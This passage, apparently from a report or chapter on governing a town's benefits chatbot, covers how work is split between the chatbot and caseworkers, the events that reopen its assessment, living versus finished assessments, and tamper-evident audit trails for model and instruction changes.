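This division suits the chatbot's tasks. Anyone can check in a minute whether the chatbot has named the right form. A starting date depends on the tenant's circumstances, and the town is responsible for it whether the chatbot or a caseworker works it out. So the chatbot explains the rules, and a caseworker determines the date. Determining the dates takes caseworkers 200 hours a year, at six minutes for each of 2,000 claims. They will still make some mistakes, but they can no longer copy a wrong date from the chatbot.

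The model also no longer needs the date when the tenant's income fell, so the town can remove that from her message as well.

Hydari and Muzaffar's paper presents a theory of how firms divide work, which it illustrates but does not test. It also concerns responsibility for results, not data protection. For example, after a caseworker signs off on the date, the model supplier still has a copy of the tenant's message.

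The town launches this reduced version with its own filter, keeps the model supplier under a stricter contract, and tells tenants on the page that they do not have to mention their health.

### Events that reopen the assessment

The assessment describes the chatbot as it was on the day the town finished assessing it. Some later changes would make parts of the assessment out of date, and the town lists those changes in advance.

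| Event | How the town finds out | What it repeats |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Supplier's notice, or an alarm from a daily change detector | The full set of test questions |
| New sub-processor | Notice from the processor | The figures for access and retention |
| New purpose | Often only by asking its own staff | Everything, starting with the purpose |
| New benefit rules | The town applies them anyway | The leaflets and the questions they affect |
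| Breach or court order at a supplier | Supplier's notice or the news | The assumptions it contradicts |
| More claims per caseworker | The office's own figures | The exercise with made-up transcripts |

Most events reopen only part of the assessment. If the model supplier adds a company in another country, nobody has to test the leaflets again.

A new purpose is the easiest change to miss, because a single sentence can introduce it. Suppose a team leader, tired of hopeless applications, adds a line to the chatbot's standing instructions: "Tell people with high savings that they cannot claim." The software, suppliers and data stay the same, but the chatbot now assesses eligibility, a use the town had excluded, and the AI Act's high-risk rules may now apply.

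Hydari and Muzaffar call the accumulated burden of such rules *rule debt*. A rule in an AI system's instructions may lack the owner, date and place in the official guidance that a benefits office rule normally has, and there may be no record that anyone tested it. The town therefore treats the standing instructions like a leaflet, and any change needs a second person's approval.

### A finished report or a living document

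The town still has to decide what to do with the report after it is written. The Robert Koch-Institut called its CovPass assessment a "living document" because it continually checked whether the results were still valid and occasionally published new versions. Bock and colleagues had wanted the Corona-Warn-App's assessment finished and handed over to data-protection management, and they stressed that such management meant more than appointing a data-protection officer.

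FIfF, the analysts' association, expected it to look continually for faults. In the model assessment, Bock and colleagues suggested measuring how well it worked, for example by how often somebody checked that the server was not logging uploads. That is a better indicator than the number of complaints, which may be low because nobody has looked. The town could report how many weeks have passed since its last full test.

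The Austrian Red Cross (Österreichisches Rotes Kreuz, 2020) took a position in between. It held that the assessment of its contact-tracing app had to continue as long as the app existed, and it too called the report a living document. But its data-protection officer approved each version before it went into the organisation's data-protection management system.

The dispute is partly about words, since both sides expected somebody to respond to changes. But the critics are right that if staff keep editing the same file, nobody can later tell what the town believed when it launched the chatbot, or who accepted the remaining risks. The Austrian procedure largely avoids this if the old versions stay on file. The town does the same. Someone signs and dates each version, the benefits office runs the regular checks, and an event from the list leads to a new version.

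### Recording changes between versions

Suppose the tenant complains in November that the chatbot told her in June she could not claim. The signed assessment doesn't show which model version or instructions the chatbot was using that day.

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose an audit trail for this purpose. It lists technical changes and human decisions in chronological order, so an investigator can see what changed, when, and who approved it. Their example is a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The bank needs to know which model version the customer used, which instructions and settings applied, and whether anyone had authorised an emergency change. In many organisations, this information is scattered across configuration files, development tools and emails.

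For the town, the trail would include every new model version, leaflet, filter setting and standing instruction. It would also include approvals and what Ojewale and colleagues call waivers, which are exceptions to the normal rules that are limited in time or scope. Waivers suit the untreated risks well. For example, one could record that the head of the benefits office accepts unannounced model changes until 30 June, and why. After that date, somebody would have to decide again whether to accept them.

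To make later tampering visible, each entry contains a hash calculated from its own content and the hash of the entry before it:

hash of entry *n* = SHA-256(content of entry *n* + hash of entry *n* − 1)

SHA-256 is a standard function that gives a completely different result if even one character changes. If somebody rewrites the June entry, its hash no longer matches, and anyone who repeats the calculation will notice. An administrator who controlled the whole file could still hide the change by recalculating that hash and all the later ones. Ojewale and colleagues mention outside timestamping services as a stronger protection. The town could simply email the newest hash to a neighbouring town every evening.

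The trail covers only the town's own systems unless suppliers contribute to it. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a supplier could publish a signed reference to an entry in its own records, with a few harmless details such as the model version, and keep the rest confidential. The town could then check whether the supplier had altered the entry since, but not whether the entry was true when it was made. A large supplier may also see no reason to take part for one town.

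An audit trail can also undermine the limits on retention and access. If it contained the tenants' messages, the town would keep them for as long as it kept the trail, rather than for 90 days. Ojewale and colleagues recommend recording as little personal content as possible. Bock and colleagues wanted every inspection of the logs to be logged as well, and asked for a public record of software changes, which the town could provide by listing each new model version on its website.

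Ojewale and colleagues showed that their system is technically feasible by building a small working version. They have not yet studied whether such trails help investigators or change how developers behave. They also note that a trail shows the order of events but not their cause.

By November, the town has deleted the transcript of the tenant's conversation in June. The trail shows that the team leader's sentence about savings was in the instructions that week, and that nobody had approved it. Unless the tenant took a screenshot, the town can no longer tell whether the chatbot used that sentence in its answer to her. The town can still invite her to apply, and it can ask a caseworker to check whether her claim can start in June.
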